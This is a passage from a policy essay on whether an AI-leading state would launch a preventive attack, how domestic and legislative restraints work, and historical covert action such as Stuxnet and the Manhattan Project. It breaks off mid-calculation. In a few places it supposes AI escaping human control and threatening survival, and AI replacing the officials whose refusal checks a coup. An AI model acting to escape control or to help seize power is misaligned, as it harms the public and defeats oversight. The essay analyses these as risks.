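In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios for a preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a broad range of tasks. They concluded that war was unlikely, but thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. They reach the same conclusion in the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive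 Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

A state that leads in AI is plausibly more likely to attack a rival than a state that is behind, for several reasons. The leader has the system and knows what it can do, while a state that is behind has to guess what a system nobody has finished will be able to do. The leader also knows from its own work what the last steps look like, so it can better judge how close a rival is. And it may be able to use its AI in the attack. Still, an attack by the leader could be very unlikely. The chance might be 3%, for example, compared with 1% for the follower.

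Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the revised paper's finding that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from getting there first. All of these beliefs give a state that is behind reasons to attack, but expecting a lasting benefit could give the state that is ahead a reason to wait. The state that is ahead is more dangerous if it believes an attack would make a temporary advantage permanent.

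### How large the penalty would have to be

Patell and Guest study how a government with an AI lead could reassure a rival by publicly promising not to exploit that lead. Such a promise works only if the leader would lose more than it gained by breaking it, so their model also shows how large a penalty would be needed to restrain the leader.

Let V be what an aggressive leader would gain by overpowering its rivals, and m the penalty for breaking the promise. Patell and Guest assume that the leader has a decisive strategic advantage, so the attack itself carries almost no risk. The leader then keeps its promise only if m is at least as large as V. In a variant of the model, an aggressive leader also fears that a rival will catch up if it does nothing, and expects to lose r if that happens. It now keeps its promise only if

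m > V + r.

Suppose the gain is worth 50 and the expected loss from being overtaken is 30. A penalty of 50 would restrain a leader who felt secure, but restraining one who expected to lose the lead would take more than 80.

Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would impose a cost like this on a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and the survey experiments on broken promises give little reason to think they would. Voters can also do little to a president who cannot run again, as the war on Iran showed. Patell and Guest think Congress could raise the domestic cost by insisting that the president consult it before using force, because attacking over its objections would then be open defiance.

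Penalties from abroad have a different weakness, since a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need other countries' goodwill. But a state whose attack gained it only a year or two would still have to trade and negotiate with countries that remembered the attack. Foreign opinion could therefore restrain a government that expects a temporary gain but do little to restrain one that expects a permanent one.

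Intentions may also change as power grows. New people may take office, or the same people may come to want more as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift problem". Suppose a rival would lose c in a preventive war and V_B if the leader overpowered it, and thinks there is a probability p that a restrained leader will turn aggressive. The rival then refrains from attacking only if

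p ≤ c/V_B.

Elections can make a democracy's promises less reliable, even though they are also supposed to restrain it. If a rival would lose 10 units of value in a war and 100 by being overpowered, a chance of just over 10% that it will be overpowered is enough to make it attack. The rival could reach that threshold even if it fully trusted the current president. If each presidential election had a 6% chance of bringing in someone who would exploit the lead, the chance over two elections would be about 12%.

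A lead of a few months would probably begin and end under one president, so the danger would be mainly that people already in office change their minds. A rival that feared this might prepare to sabotage the leading state's data centres. The leading state could then discover those preparations and claim that its own attack was preemptive.

The type shift problem also weakens the argument from history. Democracies built their record of avoiding preventive wars while they needed allies and feared retaliation. Patell and Guest point out that current US behavior may be a poor guide to how the country would act if others constrained it much less. The American atomic monopoly is a partial exception, but even then the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe.

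### Could the AI itself refuse?

If voters can't be relied on to punish an attack, a government could try to build restraint into its AI systems. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that describes how a developer wants an AI system to behave. An AI that followed it would refuse to help with an attack, much as an officer might refuse an unlawful order. This restraint would apply before the attack and would not depend on voters finding out.

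Developers can't yet make such refusals reliable, and someone with a copy of the underlying model can remove them easily. The AI might also help with ordinary research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor without such limits. A president who wanted to attack could order officials to change the specification. Patell and Guest would therefore require a public process for changes and have auditors check whether anyone had removed the limits. The process would at least take time, which matters when the lead is short. It would also warn legislators and voters, provided the government followed its own procedure.

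Patell and Guest also describe weapons that could fire only after an enemy had attacked, and a mechanism that would automatically lock or destroy some of the leading state's assets if that state struck first. Both would need sensors that neither side could fool. The two authors regard these ideas as highly speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

### Who would control the leader after it won

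Advocates of an American race to superintelligence often argue that the alternative is a world run by an authoritarian China. Katzke and Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that an American victory could end liberal democracy too. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other country's armed forces. The few people who controlled it, whether in a company or in the security services, would then also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States, so a coup would be far more likely to succeed. A race would increase this risk because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, without the public debate that might produce effective checks.

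If they are right, victory would remove the restraint that is supposed to make a democratic leader safer than an authoritarian one. Elections might continue, but those in charge would no longer need to win them. Weeks's comparison of dictatorships suggests that this would also endanger other countries, because leaders whose colleagues cannot remove them tend to be more willing to use force.

However, a government that gained military power abroad would not necessarily gain political power at home. The American armed forces could already defeat any group of American civilians, yet they have not taken over the country. One reason is that a coup needs the cooperation of thousands of officers, soldiers and officials, many of whom would refuse. Superintelligence would threaten democracy mainly by doing these people's work, so that their refusal no longer mattered. AI that was very good at breaking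 into foreign computers but could not replace soldiers or officials would not pose the same threat.

An AI lead large enough to let a government safely attack a nuclear power might also be large enough to let it ignore its voters. With a small lead, the government would still answer to voters and legislatures, but it would have less reason to attack. Domestic restraint therefore matters most with a medium-sized lead, when a government could badly damage a rival's AI programme but still had to answer to its own people.

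Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries should agree not to build superintelligence. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it believed the other would too. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Their case depends on both governments taking the danger seriously, because a government that thought it could win safely would not see the race as a trust dilemma.

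### Doubts that a lead would be decisive

Many scholars of war doubt that AI would give anyone such a large advantage. In a paper in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against the ones that survived. Nobody could test such an attack in realistic conditions beforehand. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep important computers off networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb.

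In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) extends these doubts to conventional war. He argues that even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose, because competent enemies make themselves unpredictable. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was a brilliant deception but also a gamble, and a quicker French and British response could have trapped the German army. An AI might find the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail. Each side in Ukraine has also found ways to counter the other's drones, from jamming signals to hanging up nets. An army that relied on AI would have to keep replacing destroyed equipment, so factory output would limit what its AI could do.

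Winning battles might not be enough either. Weisiger notes that the United States had plenty of military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. A government with an AI lead that hoped to disarm a rival permanently might therefore end up governing a hostile country or watching it rearm.

These are good reasons not to start a major war, but they are less persuasive against a limited attack. The leading government could damage China's AI programme without destroying China's nuclear weapons, but it would need to believe that China would not use them in response. Weisiger thinks AGI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin in cyber operations, though he doubts that such operations would leave an enemy defenceless. Setting back a rival's programme by six months would be much easier.

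Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The first objection applies to a leading government's bombers and missiles, but less clearly to its cyberattacks. The second is weaker if that government has already built the system its rival is working on and knows what to look for.

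Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give further reasons to doubt that states would fight a preventive war over AI. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a state would be more likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They conclude that the effect of advanced AI on international relations is very hard to predict.

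Politicians' disbelief may not last long. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan suggests that he considers the technology important, though it isn't a military assessment.

A mistaken belief in a decisive advantage could be enough to cause an attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, even if they are wrong. Weisiger similarly expects AI to be destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. Even if the sceptics are right about AI, a war could therefore still happen if the president believed those claims.

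A RAND exercise gives some idea of how such beliefs could affect domestic restraint. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants thought the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual processes. "Aggressive" need not mean a military attack, and people in an exercise do not face real consequences. But the result suggests that officials who most feared losing the lead would also be the least patient with legal reviews and congressional hearings.

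Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period when nobody knows how capable a rival's AI is, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages companies and governments to cut corners. Openness gives voters a chance to object if their government is tempted to attack, but it also makes the end of the lead easier to foresee. Clark sees a similar problem in explaining powerful AI to policymakers. Keeping them ignorant seems absurd, but the better they understand what it might do, the more reason they may see to stop a rival from getting it.

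### What a frightened public might support

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. If many voters came to share this worry, they could either hold back their own government or support force against a foreign AI programme.

Such fear could restrain a government with an AI lead. Voters who think the technology is moving too fast may want their own companies to slow down, and may distrust a president who wants to use it in an attack. They may also worry that an attack would destroy any chance of an agreement with the rival. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to study the race and finds that shared risks, such as AI escaping human control, could create conditions for cooperation.

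But voters who think that any superintelligent system could kill everyone have as much reason to fear a Chinese one as an American one, and perhaps more if they expect China to be less careful. A president could tell these voters that destroying the Chinese programme would protect humanity, which might appeal even to people who would never support a war for American dominance. There is a small hint of this in the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, where people who thought AI was dangerous were slightly more supportive of its military use.

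*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of how a government could fear AI and build it anyway. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that their own superintelligence would escape control and threaten human survival. They also see a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if they don't, an outcome they consider just as bad. They therefore build it despite the danger. They might also consider destroying China's project, which could look better than either option if they thought an attack carried less than a 10% risk of catastrophe.

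Slowing AI development at home could even strengthen the preventive motive. Suppose the United States is a year ahead and both countries are advancing at the same speed. If worried voters force American companies to work at half speed, China catches up in two years, or in one year if they force a complete pause. A president who had accepted the pause could then say that the United States had stopped for everyone's safety and China had not.

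A government that kept racing would find this argument harder to make, because it would have to explain why the technology was too dangerous for its rival but safe in its own hands. Some voters would accept that, especially if the rival was authoritarian. Others might conclude that both countries should stop. The American polls of 1954 showed that people can fear a rival without supporting a strike on it. But Americans knew then that the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. A president proposing a quick cyberattack with no expected casualties would be asking voters to accept much less.

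## Covert action, the atomic bomb and a secret government AI project

A president can try to disable a rival's AI programme without putting the idea to voters. American presidents have often attacked other governments through covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the government tries to keep its role hidden or unacknowledged. Voters and most legislators can't object to an attack they don't know about.

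### Covert action during the Cold War

Democracies almost never fight open wars against one another, but the United States secretly worked against several elected governments during the Cold War. *Democracy, War, and Covert Action* (Forsythe, 1992) lists Iran, Guatemala, Indonesia, Brazil, Chile and Nicaragua as places where the United States covertly threatened or used force.

In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert and six overt American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-3* (2021), a discussion of the book by other scholars, describes the attraction of manipulating foreign politics "without claiming credit". O'Rourke classes some of the operations as preventive because they aimed to stop a government from becoming a threat later, for example by joining the Soviet side. Only about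 four in ten covert attempts brought the American-backed side to power.

O'Rourke's count shows that a record of open wars, like the one Schweller used, leaves out most of what a democracy does to governments it fears. The count does not show that the United States would have invaded 64 countries if it could not have acted secretly. Many of the covert operations were small, and no president would have gone to war over them.

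Downes and Lilley (2010), in *Overt Peace, Covert War?*, used declassified documents on Chile to test three explanations of why democracies don't fight one another. If shared norms keep the peace, American officials should have respected the Chilean election. If checks and balances keep the peace, other parts of the government should have had a chance to object. The third explanation, selectorate theory, is that democratic leaders avoid wars they might lose because they need broad support to stay in office.

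In September 1970 President Nixon ordered the CIA to keep Salvador Allende, who had just won the most votes in Chile's presidential election, from taking office. Nixon hid part of the plan from the State Department and the American ambassador in Chile. Downes and Lilley conclude that the case fits very badly with explanations based on norms or on checks and balances. It fits selectorate theory better, since a small secret operation requires little of a leader. They still find it puzzling that American leaders went ahead even though the intervention was likely to fail and the failure to become public. Perhaps the leaders did not expect exposure to hurt them much.

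### Whom are leaders hiding from?

*Covert operations, wars, detainee destinations, and the psychology of democratic peace* argues that democratic leaders attack other democracies covertly because their own voters would regard an open attack as illegitimate. The researchers' summary in Good Authority, *Why do democratic governments so often engage in violent covert actions?*, adds that leaders sometimes try to change what the public will accept. In 1954, while the Eisenhower administration was working covertly against Guatemala's government, it was also building public support for using force openly if needed.

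If leaders hide attacks to avoid voters' moral objections, they have less need to hide an attack on an authoritarian rival, since Tomz and Weeks found that voters have weaker moral objections to attacking autocracies than democracies. An American president who secretly attacked China's AI programme might be keeping the attack secret mainly for other reasons.

Michael Poznansky's *Stasis or Decay?* starts from the same puzzle of covert force between democracies. In a later book, *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020), he argues that leaders hide interventions they can't justify legally, because openly breaking the rule against intervention would make the United States look hypocritical and damage its credibility abroad. The United States invaded Grenada openly in 1983, when it could offer some legal justification, but tried to hide its part in the 1961 invasion of Cuba. On this account,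 the law did not stop the attack on Cuba but did affect how the United States carried it out.

Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that leaders choose secrecy to keep a conflict from escalating. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots in the Korean War. American officials knew but kept quiet, because an angry public might have demanded a wider war. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* explains that a leader may want to hide a conflict from hawks at home. Secrecy can therefore be a form of restraint, and autocrats have reason to use it too.

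Carson's explanation depends on the target also preferring to keep quiet. A government may well prefer silence to a bigger war after losing some aircraft, but it has much less to gain by pretending that nothing happened if it has just lost its only chance of catching up in AI.

Some scholars think covert action is compatible with the idea that democratic institutions prevent war. *Democracy, Foreign Forces, and War* describes their arguments, including that the targets were not stable democracies and that American institutions had no chance to restrain the operations because they were secret. It suggests that these institutions may have prevented open war by forcing presidents to act covertly, even though they were too weak to prevent covert action.

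That is a benefit when covert methods are much less destructive than open ones. A few million dollars for opposition newspapers did less damage than an invasion would have. But the difference could be small for an attack on computers. If secret malware can destroy a rival's AI programme as thoroughly as bombs can, having to act covertly barely limits what a president can do.

### The sabotage of Iran's centrifuges

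The Stuxnet malware is the clearest case of a preventive attack by this method. David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in June 2012 that the operation began under President George W. Bush around 2006 and that President Obama expanded it. Iran was not about to attack the United States or Israel, but the two governments wanted to slow its enrichment of uranium. The Americans also hoped to persuade Israel not to bomb the Natanz plant. The software damaged centrifuges while making the failures look accidental, and it probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 machines at Natanz.

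Neither country had a public debate about whether to attack. In 2010, after the malware had spread beyond Natanz, a security company in Belarus discovered it while examining an infected computer. Most Americans could not have known that their government was responsible until Sanger's report, about six years after the operation began.

Obama won re-election five months after the report. Republicans, among them Senator John McCain, criticised the administration mainly for letting the secret out. Federal investigators looked for the source of the leak, and in 2016 James Cartwright, a retired general who had helped to run the operation, pleaded guilty to lying to them. Obama pardoned him the following January. Nobody at home faced serious legal trouble for the attack itself.

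Voters' lack of anger over Stuxnet is not surprising, since it killed nobody and targeted a hostile government's nuclear plant. A cyberattack on a rival's data centres could have much wider effects, and voters might be less forgiving if the rival retaliated against American hospitals or banks. But if the attack worked as cleanly as planned, Stuxnet suggests that exposure would do the president little harm.

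### When the cost depends on exposure

In the numerical example from the beginning, attacking was worth 0.80 to the leading state and peace 0.73, so any certain domestic political cost above 0.07 was enough to prevent the attack. Suppose now that the attack would cost the leader 0.15, but only if the public finds out who did it. If the probability of exposure is q, the expected cost is 0.15q. It deters the attack only if

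0.15q > 0.07, or q > 0.07 / 0.15 ≈ 0.47.

A leader who puts the chance of exposure below about 47% therefore attacks, even though the penalty is more than twice what would be enough if exposure were certain. The table gives the chance of exposure needed to deter an attack for different penalties and expectations of decline.

| Rival's chance of winning a later war | Penalty of 0.15 if exposed | Penalty of 0.30 if exposed | Penalty of 0.50 if exposed |
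| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 47% | 23% | 14% |
| 0.7 | Never deters | 83% | 50% |
| 0.9 | Never deters | Never deters | 86% |

Secrecy can also make an attack less likely to succeed, because a government that hides its role may have to use weaker weapons, involve fewer experts and do without allies. If this lowers the chance of winning from 0.90 to 0.85, the expected value of attacking is only 0.75, which is 0.02 more than peace. A 13% chance of exposure is then enough to deter the government from attacking. Covert action was much less dangerous to peace when it was ineffective, so AI that makes it more effective is a reason to worry.

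The risk of exposure restrains a leader only if exposure would come while the leader still has something to lose. The CIA publicly acknowledged its role in Iran's 1953 coup sixty years later, when nobody who had ordered it was alive to answer for it. A second-term president may expect to leave office before a secret comes out, even if it stays hidden for only a few years.

According to the lecture slides *318 IR Lecture 27*, a secret can get out through dissenters inside the government, another state with good intelligence, or the target itself. The slides add that cheap communications have made secrets harder to keep. But people can learn of an attack without knowing who was behind it. China would notice at once if its data centres failed, and its government would probably blame the United States. American voters might reasonably doubt that accusation, particularly if their own president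 denied it.

### Who knew about the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project is the closest precedent for a secret government project to build a decisive technology. It cost about $2 billion and employed some 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. The government hid the bomb from the public, but the project is not a precedent for a preventive attack, because Congress had openly declared war on Japan in December 1941.

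For the first year and a half of the atomic bomb project, the army paid for it from general military funds without telling Congress what the money was for. By 1944 the sums had grown too large for this. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General Marshall and the science administrator Vannevar Bush told House Speaker Sam Rayburn and the House majority and minority leaders about the project. They told four senators in June. The seven agreed to get the funding approved without explaining it to their colleagues. In the spring of 1945, after some House members had begun asking where the money was going, a handful of members visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

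The congressional leaders had a say over the project's funding, at least in theory, but not over how the bomb would be used. Voters gave Roosevelt a fourth term in November 1944 without knowing the project existed. Harry Truman, whom they elected as vice president, didn't know much more. As a senator in 1943, he had started to look into the project's spending but stopped when Stimson asked him to. He received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after becoming president.

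The advice on using the bomb came from the Interim Committee, which Stimson set up in May 1945. Its eight members were officials, scientists who managed government research, and James Byrnes, who represented Truman. Four physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised them, but no sitting member of Congress took part. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

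Some insiders objected. Ralph Bard, the navy's under secretary and a member of the committee, changed his mind and wrote on 27 June that the United States should give Japan a few days' warning. In July, Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender. General Groves held up the petition in official channels, and it didn't reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. Telling a newspaper or a senator about the bomb would have been a crime, so the dissenters could object only within the government.

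The United States hid the atomic bomb project from Americans much more successfully than from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed designs to Soviet intelligence. When Truman hinted to Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon, Stalin already knew about it, but nearly all of Congress did not. A secret AI project could easily frighten a rival whose spies learned of it, while American legislators knew too little to object.

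### Britain's veto

The British government had more formal power over the bomb than Congress did. British scientists had done important early work on it, and Churchill wanted Britain to share in the American project. In the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943, he and Roosevelt promised that neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent.

The Quebec Agreement shows that a secret project can include a check that applies before an attack. Britain was a partner in the project, so it already knew of the plan, and its consent did not depend on public opinion. On 4 July 1945, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson formally gave Britain's consent to using the bomb against Japan, at a meeting of the committee that ran the partnership. But Churchill had approved the request quickly and without consulting his cabinet, and nobody can tell whether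 the United States would have obeyed a refusal.

The veto ended after Congress heard about it. When Congress passed the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, which sharply limited the sharing of nuclear secrets, most of the act's supporters did not know that the Quebec Agreement existed. In May 1947 Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, told the congressional committee on atomic energy about the agreement. Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper were appalled that a foreign government could forbid the United States to use its own weapon, and they wanted the veto removed before Congress approved aid to Europe. Britain needed the aid, and in January 1948 it gave up its right of consent in return for a limited exchange of technical information. It also agreed to let the United States have more of the available uranium.

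In this case, giving the legislature more information removed a restraint on the executive. The senators objected to the agreement because it made the United States depend on another country, not because they particularly wanted to attack anyone. Today's legislators would probably object to giving an ally a veto over American AI for the same reason. The agreement also had few defenders because secrecy had kept potential supporters from learning of it.

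For the last year and a half of its nuclear monopoly, the United States was no longer bound by its promise to get Britain's permission before using the bomb. Britain kept some leverage because American bombers could not easily reach the Soviet Union from home and still needed British airfields. In 1952 Truman and Churchill publicly declared that using American bases in Britain in an emergency would be a joint decision.

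### What a president must tell Congress now

Congress wrote the current rules on covert action largely in response to scandals, beginning with the CIA's activities in the 1960s and 1970s. Before a covert action, the president must sign a finding, a written decision that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding may not authorise anything that violates the Constitution or a US statute. The president must report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation begins.

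These requirements have several exceptions. In an emergency, the president can decide first and complete the written finding up to 48 hours later, by which time a six-hour cyberattack would be over. In "extraordinary circumstances", the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight": the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. If the president gives no prior notice, the law requires a report "in a timely fashion", a phrase that Congress and the White House have long interpreted differently. Patell and Guest point out that these exceptions could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely, because after 180 days the president can extend the restriction by telling the eight leaders that extraordinary circumstances continue.

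In January 1986 President Reagan signed a finding that authorised arms sales to Iran and told the CIA not to inform Congress. Legislators learned of the sales only that November, after a Lebanese magazine published the story.

Even prompt notice gives the eight leaders no power to refuse. They also can't discuss what they hear with colleagues or, usually, with their own experts. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could neither fully evaluate nor endorse a secret surveillance programme without consulting staff or lawyers. The programme continued. Leaders who oppose an operation can argue with the president or try to cut off its funding later, but neither is likely to stop an attack due to start the next morning.

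The rules on covert action exclude "traditional military activities", which Congress declared in 2018 to include clandestine military operations in cyberspace. If the armed forces carried out the cyberattack, the president would need no finding. The defence secretary would have to notify the armed services and defence appropriations committees within 48 hours after a sensitive cyber operation. More legislators would hear about a military attack than about one that the president reported only to the Gang of Eight, but too late to prevent it. A president can influence which rules apply by choosing who carries out the attack.

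A separate law covers the weapon itself. A special access program is a defence programme that limits who may know of it more tightly than ordinary classification does. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees at least 30 days before starting one, and report on all of them every year. But the defence secretary can waive the normal reporting for a programme. According to Patell and Guest, information about a waived programme goes only to the chair, the senior minority member, the staff director and a designated security manager of each committee concerned. An AI system for attacking foreign networks could well qualify.

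Still, this is more oversight than the Manhattan Project had. Someone in the opposition party is almost sure to hear of a long-running programme, and officials who hide it from the designated legislators break the law. But the rules do much more to ensure that Congress learns a weapon exists than to give Congress a say in whether the weapon is used.

### Two proposals for reform

Ashley Deeks, the former State Department lawyer who criticised the legal case for the war on Iran, worries that even a well-informed legislator might not understand a secret AI programme. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), she describes national security decisions as one black box, because secrecy hides them from the public and most of Congress, and AI systems as another, because even their users often can't tell how they reach their results. Using AI in a secret programme makes it very hard for outsiders to check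 whether the government is acting lawfully and competently.

Suppose eight legislators are briefed on an AI system's forecast that a cyberattack has a 90% chance of disabling a rival's programme and that the rival almost certainly won't retaliate. To object effectively, they would need to know how the system produced this forecast, how often its past forecasts had been right, and whether officials had asked it leading questions. In 2002 members of Congress could at least ask which human sources had reported on Iraqi weapons, though few read the classified estimate carefully.

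Deeks proposes a law for the riskiest national security uses of AI, modelled on the one for covert action, that would require the president to approve such uses and inform Congress. It would make a named person responsible for the decision and create a record of it. But a law that copied the covert action rules would copy their exceptions too, unless Congress left them out. Deeks also looks for help from outside the usual institutions, including allied governments that work with the United States and technology companies that supply its government, since both may see things that voters cannot.

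Patell and Guest would tighten those exceptions. Congress could replace "a timely fashion" with a fixed deadline, abolish the 180-day extension, and require notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees whenever a covert action might amount to a use of force. They would also bar waived status for programmes that develop weapons with the help of AI. The Pentagon could declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression.

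These changes would raise the chance that somebody objects in time, but not by much. With a fixed deadline after the attack, legislators would only learn of it sooner. Notifying more committees before the attack would do more, because dozens of members and their staff would then know the plan, but presidents would resist it for that reason. Patell and Guest also acknowledge that new rules on secret AI weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were close and give it a reason to strike first.

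### What is public about the American AI effort

No public evidence shows that the US government has a secret project to build superintelligent AI, though several recent names could suggest that it does. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) makes clear in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the change does not reflect any new technical achievement.

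On 4 October, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its stated job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and to consult companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others.

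The body includes a personnel director and a consumer protection official, so it looks more like a policy committee than a weapons laboratory, and the announcement did not mention building a model or attacking a rival's. Choosing an intelligence chief to lead it suggests that the administration thinks of AI partly as a security matter, and would make it easier to classify some of the work.

The government has been more secretive about how it tests companies' models. A June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a classified process to measure what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access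 to these models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the order expressly avoids creating a mandatory licence.

Officials finished the framework around the start of August but have not published it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large AI companies have read it, while open-source developers were mostly left out. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued to obtain it in September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive is choosing which companies may release products, and to whom, without a law authorising it.

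On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list the government gave the group. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a covered model before its release. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that some records contained confidential business information. It refused despite reaching an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

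This shows that the executive branch can set up a secret arrangement for the most capable AI without a vote in Congress, and that voters would know about it only in outline. It isn't evidence of a plan to attack anyone. A government might reasonably hide how it tests models for hacking skills, and a company's customer list is an ordinary commercial secret. But the secrecy also leaves allies uncertain. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally without access to the leading models would be in a far weaker position than Britain was in 1943.

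The lack of evidence for a secret project is only moderately reassuring, since a well-hidden project would leave little evidence. But a government would need an enormous number of chips and a great deal of electricity to train a leading model. In the 1940s the US Army could build a town in Tennessee for the atomic bomb project without newspapers reporting its purpose. Commercial satellites, chip suppliers and electricity companies would make such secrecy harder today. A small team using a model that a company had already trained would be much easier to hide.

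### Leaks, dissent and internal lawyers

Secret programmes have restraints of their own. They need engineers, analysts, lawyers and commanders, any of whom may refuse to help or may tell outsiders. Officials who expect a secret to come out will also behave more carefully from the start.

The best evidence for this is the surveillance programme that troubled Senator Rockefeller. President Bush authorised it in October 2001, and government lawyers approved it. In March 2004 Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, and James Comey, the acting attorney general, concluded that part of it was unlawful. Bush considered the programme vital and renewed it anyway, but he agreed to change it when they and the director of the FBI prepared to resign. By then it had been running for more than two years.

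*The New York Times* learned of the programme in 2004, before Bush was re-elected, but held its report until December 2005 at the administration's request.

A six-hour attack leaves no time for a new lawyer to come in and reconsider it, so internal lawyers can stop one only during the planning. A president can also choose which lawyers to ask. The list of withheld records on the AI testing framework includes a draft order with a discussion of legal authority involving the Office of Legal Counsel. Lawyers evidently had some part in the work, but outsiders cannot tell whether they objected. The removal of senior military lawyers before the war on Iran shows that such lawyers' independence depends on the people they advise.

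Leaks before an attack have not always prevented it either. Months before the Bay of Pigs landing in April 1961, American newspapers reported that Cuban exiles were training for an invasion. President Kennedy went ahead, though he cut back the air strikes to hide the American role, which made failure more likely. The invasion was a humiliating public failure, but Kennedy's approval in Gallup's polls then rose to 83%.

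Exposure hurt Reagan much more. After Americans learned of the secret arms sales to Iran, his approval fell from 67% to 46% within about a month in *New York Times* and CBS polls. Reagan had sold weapons to an enemy, whereas Kennedy had attacked one. Along with Stuxnet, the two scandals suggest that voters mind a secret much less when it is an attack on a government they dislike. The penalty of 0.15 in the example may therefore be too high for an attack on an authoritarian rival. If so, a leader might attack even if exposure were certain.

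Whistleblowers can also legally go to Congress if they follow the rules. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a provision that would require inspectors general to give security guidance within seven days to anyone who says they intend to contact the intelligence committees. That would be soon enough to be useful in a programme that takes months to prepare, but an official who first heard of an attack the day before would have to either stay silent or break the law.

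How much protection leaks provide depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each insider has a 1% chance of revealing an attack while it still matters politically, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of n insiders does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

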